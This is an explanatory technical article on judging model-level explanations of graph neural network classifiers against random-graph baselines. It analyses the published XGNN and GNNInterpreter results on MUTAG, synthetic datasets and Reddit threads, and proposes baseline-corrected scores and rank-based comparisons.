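# Random-graph baselines for judging explanations of graph classifiers

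## What does it mean for a classifier to score an explanation graph?

A graph classifier is a program that takes a network of connected items, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and assigns it to one of several classes. It is usually a graph neural network (GNN), which learns the task from labelled examples and ends up with thousands of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. One family of methods tries to find out what a classifier responds to by generating a new graph that it assigns to a chosen class with high probability. This is called the explanation graph. A random-graph baseline checks these methods by running randomly generated graphs through the same classifier and recording the probabilities it gives for that class. If random graphs score nearly as high as the explanation graph, its high score is poor evidence that the method has found what the classifier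 responds to.

### From a molecule to a class probability

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A computer usually stores it as three tables. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The node feature matrix has a row of numbers for each node, and the edge feature matrix does the same for each edge. In a molecule, the node features encode the chemical element (a 1 in the position for carbon, say, and 0 in the others), and an edge feature might give the type of bond. MUTAG, the most common dataset in this field, contains 188 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Its graphs leave out hydrogen and average about 18 atoms and 20 bonds.

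Nitromethane is a small example. Without its hydrogens, it has four atoms: a nitrogen joined to one carbon and two oxygens. The steps below follow the plain classifier in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), reduced to one layer and one number per atom, with made-up weights that keep the arithmetic short.

The classifier begins with message passing. For each node $i$ it adds up the features $x_j$ of the neighbouring nodes to get a message $m_i$, and combines this with the node's own features:

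$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{neighbor}}\, m_i + W_{\text{root}}\, x_i + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the weights give each atom its number of oxygen neighbours minus 1, plus 1 if the atom is a nitrogen. The nitrogen gets 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The carbon and the oxygens have no oxygen neighbours and are not nitrogens, so each gets −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

Pooling then reduces the atoms' numbers to a single description of the whole graph, here their average, (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A last layer converts the pooled value into one unbounded score per class, called a logit. Let the mutagen logit be 8 times the pooled value and the non-mutagen logit a constant 3, so that nitromethane gets 4 and 3. The softmax function turns logits $\ell_c$ into class probabilities:

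$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

For nitromethane that gives 0.73 for mutagen and 0.27 for non-mutagen.

Real classifiers differ from the toy version mainly in size. The one that Wang and Shen (2022) trained on MUTAG in *GNNInterpreter* has three message-passing layers, so information travels up to three bonds, and it uses 64 numbers per atom. But the toy version already has two properties that matter later. First, its class probabilities sum to 1 for every input. Softmax has no option for "neither", so even a meaningless graph has its full probability divided among the classes. Second, the score depends on the whole graph. Nitrobenzene contains the same nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens) attached to a ring of six carbons, which lowers the average to 2/9 and the mutagen probability from 0.73 to 0.23.

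### Explaining one prediction, or a whole class

Suppose the classifier labels a molecule a mutagen and a chemist wants to know why. An instance-level explanation accounts for that one prediction, usually by identifying a subgraph of the molecule. GNNExplainer, a well-known method of this type, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge so that the prediction stays the same, then keeps the edges with high weights.

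A model-level explanation describes what sort of graph the classifier assigns to a class, such as "mutagen", rather than explaining its prediction for one molecule. Some researchers call model-level explanations global and explanations of single predictions local. In the user study for *GnnXemplar* (2025), which deals with classifiers of single nodes, participants were told to expect one local explanation per node and one global explanation per class.

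*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) points out that instance-level explanations are easier to understand because they consist of pieces of a real input, but that an expert has to work through many of them before trusting the classifier. Model-level explanations need less checking, but the generated graph may not correspond to anything that exists, leaving no real molecule to compare it with.

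### How XGNN and GNNInterpreter generate their graphs

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, presented what they believed to be the first model-level method for GNNs. XGNN builds a graph one edge at a time, typically starting from a single carbon atom for MUTAG. At each step a second neural network, the generator, picks a node in the current graph and joins it either to another existing node or to a new atom from a list of allowed elements. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The main part of the reward is the classifier's probability for the target class minus $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes; XGNN also makes ten trial completions of the graph and adds their average reward. A penalty applies when the graph breaks a hand-written rule. The rules allow at most one edge between two nodes, limit the number of nodes,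 and, for molecules, forbid any atom from having more bonds than its valency permits. If a step's total reward is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

GNNInterpreter does without the second network and uses the classifier's own gradient to work out which small changes to the graph would raise the score, then makes them. Because an edge is either present or absent and can't change by a small amount, Wang and Shen attach a probability $\theta_{ij}$ to every possible pair of nodes and run the classifier on soft edges with values between 0 and 1, where each message is weighted by the value of the edge that carries it. Each round samples ten of these soft graphs, computes how the objective responds to each $\theta_{ij}$ and adjusts the probabilities to increase the objective. Extra terms limit the number of edges and favour connected graphs. The method treats node and edge categories, such as the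 chemical element, in the same way. When the probabilities settle, they define a distribution from which one can draw any number of ordinary graphs with whole edges.

The objective that GNNInterpreter maximises has two parts:

$$L(G) = \phi_c(G) + \mu \cdot \cos\big(\psi(G),\, \bar{\psi}_c\big)$$

$\phi_c(G)$ is the logit of the target class $c$. $\psi$ gives the graph's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the whole graph inside the classifier (the pooled value, in the nitromethane example). $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average embedding of all training graphs in class $c$. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The weight $\mu$ sets how much the cosine contributes to the score; Wang and Shen used 10 for MUTAG and 1 for their other datasets.

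The second part replaces XGNN's hand-written rules. Wang and Shen argue that the logit alone can lead the search to graphs quite unlike the training data, where a high score is mathematically sound but uninformative. In their test on the mutagen class, dropping the cosine term produced graphs with higher logits but no nitro groups. The term's practical effect is less clear. In 2024, Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *[Re] Gnninterpreter*, a reproduction of the whole paper. Setting $\mu$ to zero left the explanation graph unchanged for 19 of the 20 random seeds they checked.

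### Why the grade is a class probability

One way to judge an explanation graph is to run it through the classifier and record the probability it assigns to the target class. Yuan, Tang and colleagues printed this probability next to each graph that XGNN produced. Wang and Shen drew 1,000 explanation graphs for each class and reported the mean and standard deviation of the target class's probability. On MUTAG, the means were 0.986 for mutagens and 0.991 for non-mutagens with XGNN, and 1.000 for both with GNNInterpreter. Vasilcoiu and colleagues kept the measure but found that results depended heavily on the random starting values, so they trained 100 generators for each class, drew 1,000 graphs from each, and counted a generator as good if its average probability for that class reached 0.9.

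This measure is useful because it doesn't require a known correct explanation, and none exists. The people who build a synthetic dataset know what rule separates its classes, but the classifier may have learned another rule that works on the same data. Wang and Shen found an example with their Motif dataset, in which each class has a small characteristic subgraph. One of these is a five-node figure called House-X. The classifier had a test accuracy of 99.6%, but when they made eight false variants of House-X and attached each to 5,000 base graphs, it put between 55% and 88% of the graphs in each set into the House-X class. An explanation graph that showed only the real House-X would have matched the dataset's rule but misdescribed the classifier's.

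So Wang and Shen fall back on the classifier's own output, and infer from a probability close to 1 that the graph contains the features the classifier detects for that class. (Whether a method should be graded on much the same quantity it maximises is a separate worry.)

Even the average score needs careful reading. For the class House in the Motif dataset, Wang and Shen report a mean of 0.918 with a standard deviation of 0.268. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.274, so nearly all of the 1,000 graphs must have scored close to 1 or close to 0. The classifier scored about 92 of every 100 graphs near 1 and the other 8 near 0, and it was 92% confident on hardly any of them.

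### What would an arbitrary graph score?

The larger difficulty with a score like 0.99 is that there is nothing to compare it with. In a graph made only of carbon atoms, however they are connected, no atom has an oxygen neighbour. The toy classifier therefore computes a pooled value of 0 and logits of 0 and 3, which give non-mutagen a probability of 0.95. A method that offered one such graph as its explanation of "non-mutagen" could truthfully report that score, but any other all-carbon graph would have scored the same.

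A modest score can make an explanation look worse than it is. When Yuan, Tang and colleagues limited XGNN to three nodes and asked for a graph with a cycle, the result scored only 0.7544. They note that no other three-node graph scores higher.

The simplest baseline is the uniform chance level, $1/K$ for $K$ classes, which is 0.5 for MUTAG and 0.2 for a dataset with five classes. XGNN's reward subtracts this amount from the class probability, and Wang and Shen call an average of 0.742 for one class of their five-class Shape dataset reasonably high compared with 0.2. However, $1/K$ describes a guesser with no preference among the classes. A trained classifier need not behave like that on unfamiliar graphs, and the toy classifier doesn't.

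The random baseline replaces this assumption with a measurement. Generate $n$ random graphs $R_1, \dots, R_n$, run them through the classifier under study, and average the probability of each class:

$$b_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_c(R_i)$$

Each graph's class probabilities sum to 1, so the values $b_c$ also sum to 1, and their average over the $K$ classes is $1/K$ even if the classifier strongly favors some classes. The baseline therefore has to be reported separately for each class. Wang and Shen measured per-class baselines in an appendix, and for most classes they are far from the uniform chance level of $1/K$.

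Generating random graphs requires choosing a null model, which is the rule for producing them. Two such rules come up in this literature.

In a Gilbert graph, each possible edge is present independently with a fixed probability $p$. Eighteen nodes form 153 pairs, so matching MUTAG's average of about 20 edges requires a $p of roughly 0.13$. At that setting, between one and two of the eighteen atoms will have no bonds on average. GNNInterpreter draws from a more flexible version of this model, in which every pair has its own probability $\theta_{ij}$. A plain Gilbert graph is roughly what it would produce without optimisation.

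A Gabriel graph is built from points scattered over a plane. An edge joins two points if the circle whose diameter is the line between them has no other point inside it or on it. For points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the circle has its centre at (2, 0) and a radius of 2. A third point at (2, 1) would fall inside the circle and block the edge, while one at (2, 3) would not. Edges therefore tend to join near neighbours. The graph is also always connected, so it has none of the isolated nodes found in a sparse Gilbert graph. Wang and Shen's baseline used 1,000 Gabriel graphs for each dataset, with the number of nodes set to the dataset's average.

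## What happened when trained classifiers were given random graphs?

Wang and Shen ran this test on six classifiers, one trained on MUTAG and five trained on synthetic datasets, where a known rule decides each graph's class.

| Dataset | Classes | Average nodes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagen; nonmutagen | 17.93 | 0.9468 |
| Is_Acyclic | Cyclic (the graph has a cycle, meaning a closed loop of edges); acyclic | 28.46 | 1.0000 |
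| ColorConsistency | Consistent (every edge has the colour you get by mixing the colours of its two nodes); inconsistent | 52.33 | 0.9963 |
| Cyclicity | Red cyclic; green cyclic (a cycle with edges all of that colour); acyclic (no cycle, or one of mixed colours) | 52.51 | 0.9921 |
| Motif | House; House-X; Complete-4; Complete-5 (the graph contains that small figure); Others | 57.07 | 0.9964 |
| Shape | Lollipop; Wheel; Grid; Star (the whole graph has roughly that shape); Others | 30.17 | 0.9725 |

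Complete-4 is four nodes that all have edges to one another, and Complete-5 is the same with five. House is a square with a triangular roof, and House-X adds the square's two diagonals. Four of the classifiers are graph convolutional networks, the simplest common type of GNN. Cyclicity and ColorConsistency have coloured edges, so Wang and Shen chose two other types that can take edge features as input. Any result shared by all six classifiers is therefore not specific to one architecture.

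All six look very accurate, but the MUTAG figure is somewhat suspect. The dataset has 188 molecules, and 0.9468 is 178/188. Wang and Shen also report F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 0.961 for mutagens and 0.917 for nonmutagens. Of all the test sets that could be drawn from the 188 molecules, only the complete set reproduces all three numbers, with 123 mutagens and 55 nonmutagens classified correctly. Unless the figures are averages over several runs, the "test" accuracy probably includes the classifier's training molecules. That would help explain why Vasilcoiu and colleagues got only 0.8333 when they tested the released MUTAG classifier on the split in the original notebooks. When they trained the same design five times from scratch, accuracy averaged 0.7222. The released classifiers for Motif and Shape did at least as well as Wang and Shen report.

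### Most of the probability goes to one class

For each dataset, Wang and Shen averaged the class probabilities over 1,000 random graphs. They left out the class Others for Motif and Shape. The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so subtraction gives the missing means. The table marks these values as arithmetic.

| Dataset | Class | Mean probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagen | 0.068 | 0.251 |
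| | Nonmutagen | 0.932 | 0.251 |
| Is_Acyclic | Cyclic | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| | Acyclic | 0.857 | 0.155 |
| ColorConsistency | Consistent | 0.017 | 0.118 |
| | Inconsistent | 0.983 | 0.118 |
| Cyclicity | Red cyclic | 0.023 | 0.143 |
| | Green cyclic | 0.015 | 0.118 |
| | Acyclic | 0.962 | 0.183 |
| Motif | House | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | House-X | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Complete-4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Complete-5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
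| | Others | about 1.000 (arithmetic) | not reported |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.214 | 0.301 |
| | Wheel | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Grid | 0.151 | 0.307 |
| | Star | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Others | about 0.635 (arithmetic) | not reported |

In five of the six datasets, the classifier gives one class an average probability of at least 0.857 on random graphs. Uniform chance would be 0.5 in the two-class datasets, 0.33 in Cyclicity and 0.2 in Motif. The class that receives most of the random graphs is the classifier's default class.

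Wang and Shen noticed the pattern and called it very interesting. They describe the default as the "negative" class, which represents the absence of a feature, and give MUTAG, Cyclicity, Is_Acyclic and ColorConsistency as examples. Motif isn't on their list, but it is the most extreme case once the missing class, Others, is included. Each of Motif's four printed zeros represents a mean below 0.0005, so Others must have received more than 0.998.

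Shape is the exception. Others still scores highest, but Lollipop scores slightly above the uniform chance level of 0.2 and Grid slightly below it, while Wheel and Star score zero. Saying that random graphs score low on this classifier would therefore be true for Wheel and Star but misleading for Lollipop and Grid.

In their reproduction, Vasilcoiu and colleagues added a dataset of Reddit threads, in which nodes are users and edges are replies. The two classes are question-and-answer threads and general discussions. Given random graphs of at most 50 nodes, the classifier assigned the discussion class an average probability of 0.9887.

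### The same average can hide two different classifiers

The mean score of 0.068 for mutagen could arise because all the random graphs score about 0.07, or because about 7 in every 100 score near 1 and the rest score near 0. The standard deviation helps distinguish these cases, as it did for GNNInterpreter's House explanations.

Let $X$ be the score of a random graph, $m$ its mean and $s$ its standard deviation. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so $X^2 \le X$, and therefore

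$$s^2 = E[X^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, and it reaches that limit only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. The distance from the limit is informative too:

$$m(1-m) - s^2 = E[X(1-X)]$$

The quantity $X(1-X)$ is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and rises to 0.25 for a score of 0.5, so its average measures how close the scores are to 0.5. None of this requires the individual scores, which Wang and Shen did not publish.

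| Dataset and class | Reported standard deviation | Largest possible for that mean |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagen | 0.251 | 0.252 |
| Cyclicity, green cyclic | 0.118 | 0.122 |
| Cyclicity, red cyclic | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| ColorConsistency, consistent | 0.118 | 0.129 |
| Shape, grid | 0.307 | 0.358 |
| Shape, lollipop | 0.301 | 0.410 |
| Is_Acyclic, cyclic | 0.155 | 0.350 |

MUTAG is almost exactly at the limit. Any graph with a score between 0.1 and 0.9 adds at least 0.09 to the total of $X(1-X)$, and the published figures allow only about a dozen such graphs in 1,000, even with the least favourable rounding. The classifier therefore gives almost every random graph a score near 0 or 1, confidently labelling about 930 in 1,000 as nonmutagens and about 70 as mutagens.

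A separate experiment with the same classifier supports the same conclusion. Wang and Shen attached 15 nodes to each of 1,000 small Gabriel graphs, with zero to five nitro groups among the added nodes. For each of the six resulting sets, they reported the average mutagen probability and the share of graphs that the classifier labelled mutagens. With three nitro groups, the average was 0.2407 and the share 24.2%; with four, they were 0.6002 and 60.4%. The average and the share never differ by more than 0.004, as one would expect if nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

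The Is_Acyclic classifier, by contrast, gave many random graphs an intermediate probability of being cyclic, but rarely a high one. If it had split the graphs with full confidence, the standard deviation would have been 0.350, more than twice the reported 0.155. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie far above its mean, at most about 4% of the graphs can have scored 0.9 or more for Cyclic.

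This difference matters to anyone who uses the baseline to judge a single explanation graph. About one random graph in fifteen gets a mutagen score near 1, although the averages alone make a high score look harder to get by luck for Mutagen (baseline 0.068) than for Cyclic (baseline 0.143). Ten random graphs give about an even chance of finding at least one that scores near 1. A researcher who generated a few dozen and kept the best would almost certainly have a near-perfect "explanation" of the mutagen class without using any explanation method.

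Cyclicity and ColorConsistency resemble MUTAG, since at most about 4% of their random graphs can have scored between 0.1 and 0.9 for the default class. For Shape, the Grid scores are fairly near the limit but the Lollipop scores are further away, so the classifier must have given many graphs a middling probability of being lollipops.

The zeros in Motif mean that no random graph scored as high as 0.02 for any of the four figures. If even one of the 1,000 graphs had scored 0.02 for House, the standard deviation would have been above 0.0006, and the table would show 0.001. No random graph scored that high for Wheel or Star in the Shape dataset either.

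These standard deviations describe how much individual graphs differ, not the uncertainty of the mean. That uncertainty is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, which gives 0.008 for MUTAG. A thousand graphs are plenty for estimating one classifier's average. They don't measure how much the baseline would change if someone trained it again, and Wang and Shen tested only one classifier per dataset. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.127 across Vasilcoiu and colleagues' five retrained MUTAG classifiers, so there is little reason to expect the same baseline from each of them.

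### Is the default class the right answer?

The rules that define the classes in the synthetic datasets also apply to random graphs. A random graph can therefore belong to one of these classes, so it is often wrong to read the baselines for these datasets as a list of mistakes.

If the random graphs really are Gabriel graphs, three of Motif's four figures cannot occur in them. Any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90°. The point at the corner of that angle lies inside or on the circle whose diameter joins the other two, so it blocks the edge between them. A Gabriel graph therefore never contains four nodes that are all joined to one another. Complete-4 is such a group, and Complete-5 and House-X each contain one. Only House could occur, and it would also need the right node colours. "Others" is therefore almost always the correct label, and the classifier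 got it right.

ColorConsistency is similar, provided that Wang and Shen drew the colours at random. A single wrong edge makes a graph inconsistent, and a connected graph of 52 nodes has at least 51 edges, so the chance that all of them match is negligible. The default class is therefore correct for these graphs, and the occasional confident predictions of "consistent" are errors.

In Is_Acyclic, the default class is wrong. A connected graph with 28 nodes and no cycles has exactly 27 edges. A Gabriel graph on 28 randomly scattered points normally has well over 27, and each extra edge creates a cycle. Nearly all the random graphs should therefore count as cyclic, but the classifier gave that class an average probability of 0.143. By the same inequality as before, it must have labelled at least 84% of them acyclic, despite its test accuracy of 1.0000. I would call this the most striking of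 the six results if it weren't for the doubts about the generator discussed below.

For Shape the correct label is again Others, which covers random graphs with no particular shape, so over a third of the average probability went to wrong classes. For Cyclicity the random graphs have no clear correct label. The training graphs contain at most one cycle, because the procedure that builds them removes edges until no more than one is left, whereas a Gabriel graph of 52 nodes contains many. If the edge colours are random, some of those cycles will be all red, some all green and most mixed, and the dataset's rule does not cover such a graph. MUTAG has no labelling rule. Whether a substance causes mutations has to be tested in a laboratory, and most random arrangements of atoms are not real substances.

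### What the appendix leaves out

The largest gap is that the appendix gives the type and size of the random graphs but no rule for assigning their features. MUTAG, Motif and ColorConsistency need a category for every node, and Cyclicity and ColorConsistency need a colour for every edge. Only Shape and Is_Acyclic are unaffected, because they have no features.

How colours and elements are assigned could change the results considerably. In Cyclicity, if each edge is red or green with equal probability, one triangle in eight is all red. If every edge had the same colour, every cycle would be that colour. In MUTAG, drawing the elements with equal probability would produce far more nitrogen and oxygen than real molecules contain, while drawing them in their real proportions would produce mostly carbon. Both procedures fit the description "random graph", and either could have produced the 0.068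 for mutagens.

The appendix also does not specify how the points were scattered or how an average such as 17.93 was converted to a whole number of nodes. It gives step-by-step procedures for building four of the training datasets but none for the random graphs.

The published code doesn't by itself remove the doubt. Vasilcoiu and colleagues worked from a repository on Wang's GitHub page and found that it closely matched the method in the paper, but they list many discrepancies in details and settings. For the House class, for example, the penalty on graph size has a weight of 5,000 in the paper and 1 in the notebooks. They wrote to Wang and Shen about such points and got no reply. They do not report checking the random-graph generator or repeating the six baselines, so the statement that these are Gabriel graphs rests on the appendix.

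Anyone with the generator and its point coordinates could test it directly. The documentation page *Gabriel Graph* puts the empty-circle rule as an inequality that every other point $r$ must satisfy if $p$ and $q$ are to share an edge:

$$\|r-p\|^2 + \|r-q\|^2 \ge \|p-q\|^2$$

A partial check is still possible without the coordinates, because a graph cannot be a Gabriel graph if it falls into separate pieces or contains four nodes all joined to one another.

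## How does the baseline change the verdict on an explanation?

Wang and Shen compared GNNInterpreter's score of 0.742 for Lollipop with the uniform chance level of 0.2. The choice of baseline made little difference, because random graphs average 0.214 for that class. It matters a great deal for Nonmutagen, where chance is 0.5 but random graphs average 0.932. A method that averaged 0.93 would look good against chance but do no better than random graphs.

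### Correcting a score for its baseline

The baseline-corrected score puts classes with different baselines on one scale. If $p$ is the average class probability of the explanation graphs and $b$ is the random baseline for the same class, then

$$s = \frac{p-b}{1-b} = 1 - \frac{1-p}{1-b}$$

Random graphs fall short of a perfect score by $1-b$ and the explanation graphs by $1-p$, so $s$ is the share of the random graphs' shortfall that the method removes. A perfect method scores 1, a method that only matches random graphs scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for chance with the same formula. Neither Wang and Shen nor Vasilcoiu and colleagues calculated this score, so the corrected values below are calculated from their published averages.

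XGNN's graphs averaged 0.991 for Nonmutagen and 0.986 for Mutagen, while random graphs averaged 0.932 and 0.068. For Nonmutagen, XGNN's shortfall from 1 was therefore 87% smaller than that of random graphs (1 − 0.009/0.068 = 0.87). For Mutagen, it was 98.5% smaller (1 − 0.014/0.932 = 0.985).

| Method and class | Average score | Random baseline | Corrected with 1/K | Corrected with the random baseline |
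|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN, Mutagen | 0.986 | 0.068 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| XGNN, Nonmutagen | 0.991 | 0.932 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| XGNN, Acyclic (Is_Acyclic) | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| XGNN, Cyclic (Is_Acyclic) | 0.076 | 0.143 | −0.85 | −0.08 |
| GNNInterpreter, Lollipop | 0.742 | 0.214 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Judged against uniform chance, XGNN does slightly better on Nonmutagen than on Mutagen. The measured baselines reverse the order and widen the gap.

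The Is_Acyclic rows look as they do because Wang and Shen, despite long tuning, could not get XGNN to produce a graph of more than two nodes for either class. Two nodes cannot form a cycle, so the graph is a correct example of Acyclic, but it explains very little. It scores 0.927, only 0.07 above the random-graph average of 0.857. When XGNN's target was Cyclic, its graphs scored below the random ones.

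When $p$ is 1, the corrected score $s$ is also 1 whatever the baseline, so GNNInterpreter's average of 1.000 for Nonmutagen does not change. That is reasonable for an average over 1,000 graphs, since about 70 in 1,000 random graphs fail and hardly any of GNNInterpreter's can have failed. For a single graph, a corrected score of 1 would be badly misleading, because most random graphs also score near 1. A single graph needs a different comparison, described below.

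### A hundred runs instead of one

Each of Wang and Shen's averages comes from one trained generator. The table shows the original random baselines beside the 100 runs per class by Vasilcoiu and colleagues. A run counted as good if it averaged at least 0.9 for the target class, and as bad if it averaged less than 0.1 or produced empty graphs.

| Class | Random baseline | Average of 100 runs | Good runs | Bad runs | Corrected score |
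|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | 0.068 | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 0.999 |
| Nonmutagen | 0.932 | 0.943 | 87% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Red cyclic | 0.023 | 0.926 | 84% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Green cyclic | 0.015 | 0.665 | 22% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Acyclic (Cyclicity) | 0.962 | 0.525 | 37% | 40% | −11.5 |
| House | 0.000 | 0.787 | 41% | 8% | 0.79 |
| House-X | 0.000 | 0.276 | 11% | 63% | 0.28 |
| Complete-4 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 6% | 91% | 0.08 |
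| Complete-5 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 7% | 82% | 0.13 |
| Lollipop | 0.214 | 0.222 | 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Wheel | 0.000 | 0.840 | 45% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Grid | 0.151 | 0.782 | 2% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Star | 0.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

These corrected scores are rougher than the earlier ones because the two columns may describe different classifiers. When Vasilcoiu and colleagues tested the released classifiers, the one for MUTAG fell well short of its published accuracy, and the one for Cyclicity reached 0.9493 instead of the published 0.9921. The accuracies for Motif and Shape closely match the published ones, so those rows are more reliable.

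With that warning, Nonmutagen looks much worse than its 87% of good runs suggests. Its average of 0.943 is only 0.011 above the baseline, which has a standard error of 0.008. A generator that drew random graphs would average 0.932 and count as a good run. In the same reproduction, XGNN averaged 0.999 for Nonmutagen, or 0.985 after correcting for the baseline. The two methods' raw averages differ by only 0.056, but XGNN removed nearly all of the baseline's shortfall from 1, while the other method removed about a sixth of it.

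Lollipop scores almost exactly at the random baseline, and even the best of its 100 runs averaged only 0.43. But in an earlier trial with five seeds and the same regularisation weights (the settings that limit graph size and favour connected graphs), Vasilcoiu and colleagues got an average of 0.7935. They had two versions of the original code, which behaved differently on the Shape dataset, and switching between them might explain the difference. The corrected score would be 0.74 from the small trial and 0.01 from the large one.

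For Acyclic, random graphs averaged 0.962, while a search designed to raise the score ended at 0.525. The search limited its graphs to about 20 nodes and the random graphs had about 52, so the two sets differed in size as well as in whether they had been optimised. The reproduction also found that on small graphs, adding or removing one edge could move the class probability from 1 to 0, which leaves little to guide the search. In some runs, it passed through high-scoring graphs and finished on graphs that scored zero.

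Where the baseline is zero, a low average means the search failed. Vasilcoiu and colleagues give two reasons why the complete figures did badly. The better one, which also fits the zero baselines, is that four or five fully joined nodes rarely occur in the small graphs that the search samples, so it never finds a starting point. They first suggested that the complete figures turn up in random graphs more often than House does, but that can't be right for sparse random graphs. House and Complete-4 both have six edges, but House spreads them over five nodes, so a Gilbert graph of 20 nodes is expected to contain 192 times as many houses as Complete-4 figures, whatever the edge probability (ignoring colours).

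Vasilcoiu and colleagues confirmed that GNNInterpreter is much faster than XGNN, taking 0.79 seconds against 38.83 for a MUTAG class, and partly confirmed that it handles different kinds of features. They rejected the claim that its explanations represent the target class better than XGNN's. In their slides, they warn that good quantitative results do not always mean faithful or realistic graphs. Their example in the paper was MUTAG, where the scores were close to perfect but the graphs did not resemble molecules from the dataset.

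### The Reddit threads

The Reddit dataset is a cleaner test because Vasilcoiu and colleagues measured its random baseline themselves, on the classifier they were explaining. They trained that classifier once, to an accuracy of 0.8650, and ran GNNInterpreter with ten seeds per class. They limited the explanation graphs to about 50 nodes to keep them readable.

| Class | Average thread | Random graphs | Explanation graphs | Corrected score |
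|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-Answer | 641 nodes, 1,472 edges | 0.0113 (arithmetic) | 0.8454 | 0.84 |
| Discussion | 218 nodes, 519 edges | 0.9887 | 0.9889 | 0.02 |

On raw scores, Discussion beats Question-Answer, but the baseline correction reverses that result. Discussion's best and worst runs both had a raw average of 0.9889, while the Question-Answer runs ranged from 0.722 to 0.892. Without the correction, the 0.9 threshold would therefore pass every Discussion run and fail every Question-Answer run.

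The graphs themselves are consistent with the corrected scores. In the Question-Answer graphs, Vasilcoiu and colleagues saw a few experts answering many questions, which is how those threads work. They describe the Discussion graphs as nearly random and say this was somewhat expected, given the baseline. This is likely because the code stops a search once the target probability reaches 0.9 and the graph is small enough. Ordinary random graphs already pass 0.9 for Discussion, so the search has almost nothing left to do.

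This is the best evidence so far that the baseline can reveal something the raw score does not show, but it comes from one classifier and two classes. Vasilcoiu and colleagues built the baseline to examine the difference in size between the classes. A graph of 50 nodes is far smaller than an average thread of either kind, but it is closer in size to a discussion, so size alone might explain the result. They do not report how they generated the random graphs, how many they drew or how much the scores varied.

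The two published summaries of the reproduction also differ. In the journal paper, Vasilcoiu and colleagues accept GNNInterpreter's claim to faithful and realistic explanations for the Reddit dataset only. In the abstract for their NeurIPS 2024 presentation, they say they could not validate the claim at all. Even the Reddit result is based on one of the two classes, since the graphs for the other were close to random.

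### When the baseline is close to 1

The corrected score of 0.02 for Discussion is less precise than it looks. The formula divides by $1-b$, which is 0.0113, and so multiplies any error in $p$ by about 88. Rounding in the fourth decimal place is enough to move the result anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03. Errors in the baseline matter just as much:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = -\frac{1-p}{(1-b)^2}$$

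The corrected score would be 0.08 if the true baseline were 0.9880, and −0.06 if it were 0.9895. The conclusion that the Discussion graphs barely differ from random ones holds in both cases, but a ranking of two methods by such scores would be unreliable.

The lowest possible corrected score is $-b/(1-b)$, which is about −0.02 for Green cyclic and −25 for Acyclic. The −11.5 in the earlier table therefore can't be averaged with the other classes' scores, because it would dominate the average.

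Log-odds are also useful here because softmax can squeeze large differences between logits into tiny differences between probabilities, and log-odds undo that. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which in a two-class classifier equals the difference between the two logits. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2.

XGNN's average scores beat the random baseline by 2.1 units of log-odds for Nonmutagen, 6.9 for Mutagen, 6.2 for Question-Answer and 0.02 for Discussion. These differences come from converting average scores to log-odds, rather than individual scores. On MUTAG, almost every random graph scores near 0 or near 1, so the log-odds of the average don't represent a typical graph. If the individual scores are available, it would be better to convert each one and compare the medians.

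Log-odds alone are not enough to judge an explanation. They have no upper limit, so one extremely confident prediction can dominate an average. A published score of 1.000 is also rounded too coarsely to convert to log-odds. Because GNNInterpreter maximises the target logit, a large gain in log-odds may show little more than that the optimisation worked.

### How to report the comparison

The random graphs and the explanations have to be scored by the same classifier and compared class by class. Ideally, a paper would also publish every random graph's score, or at least a histogram, because a mean and a standard deviation don't show how many random graphs score as high as an explanation. For the Acyclic class, XGNN's tiny explanation graph scores 0.927, while the random graphs have a mean of 0.857 and a standard deviation of 0.155. Given only these figures, XGNN's graph could have outscored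 every random graph, or been matched or beaten by up to 83% of them (the upper limit comes from Cantelli's inequality).

With the individual scores one can rank a single explanation graph among the random graphs. If $k$ of $n$ random graphs score at least as high as the explanation, then

$$P = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

is the probability that a random graph would do as well. The added 1 counts the explanation itself among the draws, so that $P$ is never zero. Take a graph that scores near 1 and treat all the random graphs near 1 as ties. For Nonmutagen, $k$ is about 930 of 1,000 and $P$ is about 0.93. For Mutagen $k$ is about 70 and $P$ is about 0.07, which misses the customary 0.05 even though the baseline is only 0.068. For House no random graph comes close and $P$ is 0.001. If log-odds separate the explanation from the random graphs near 1, they should replace the probabilities in the ranking.

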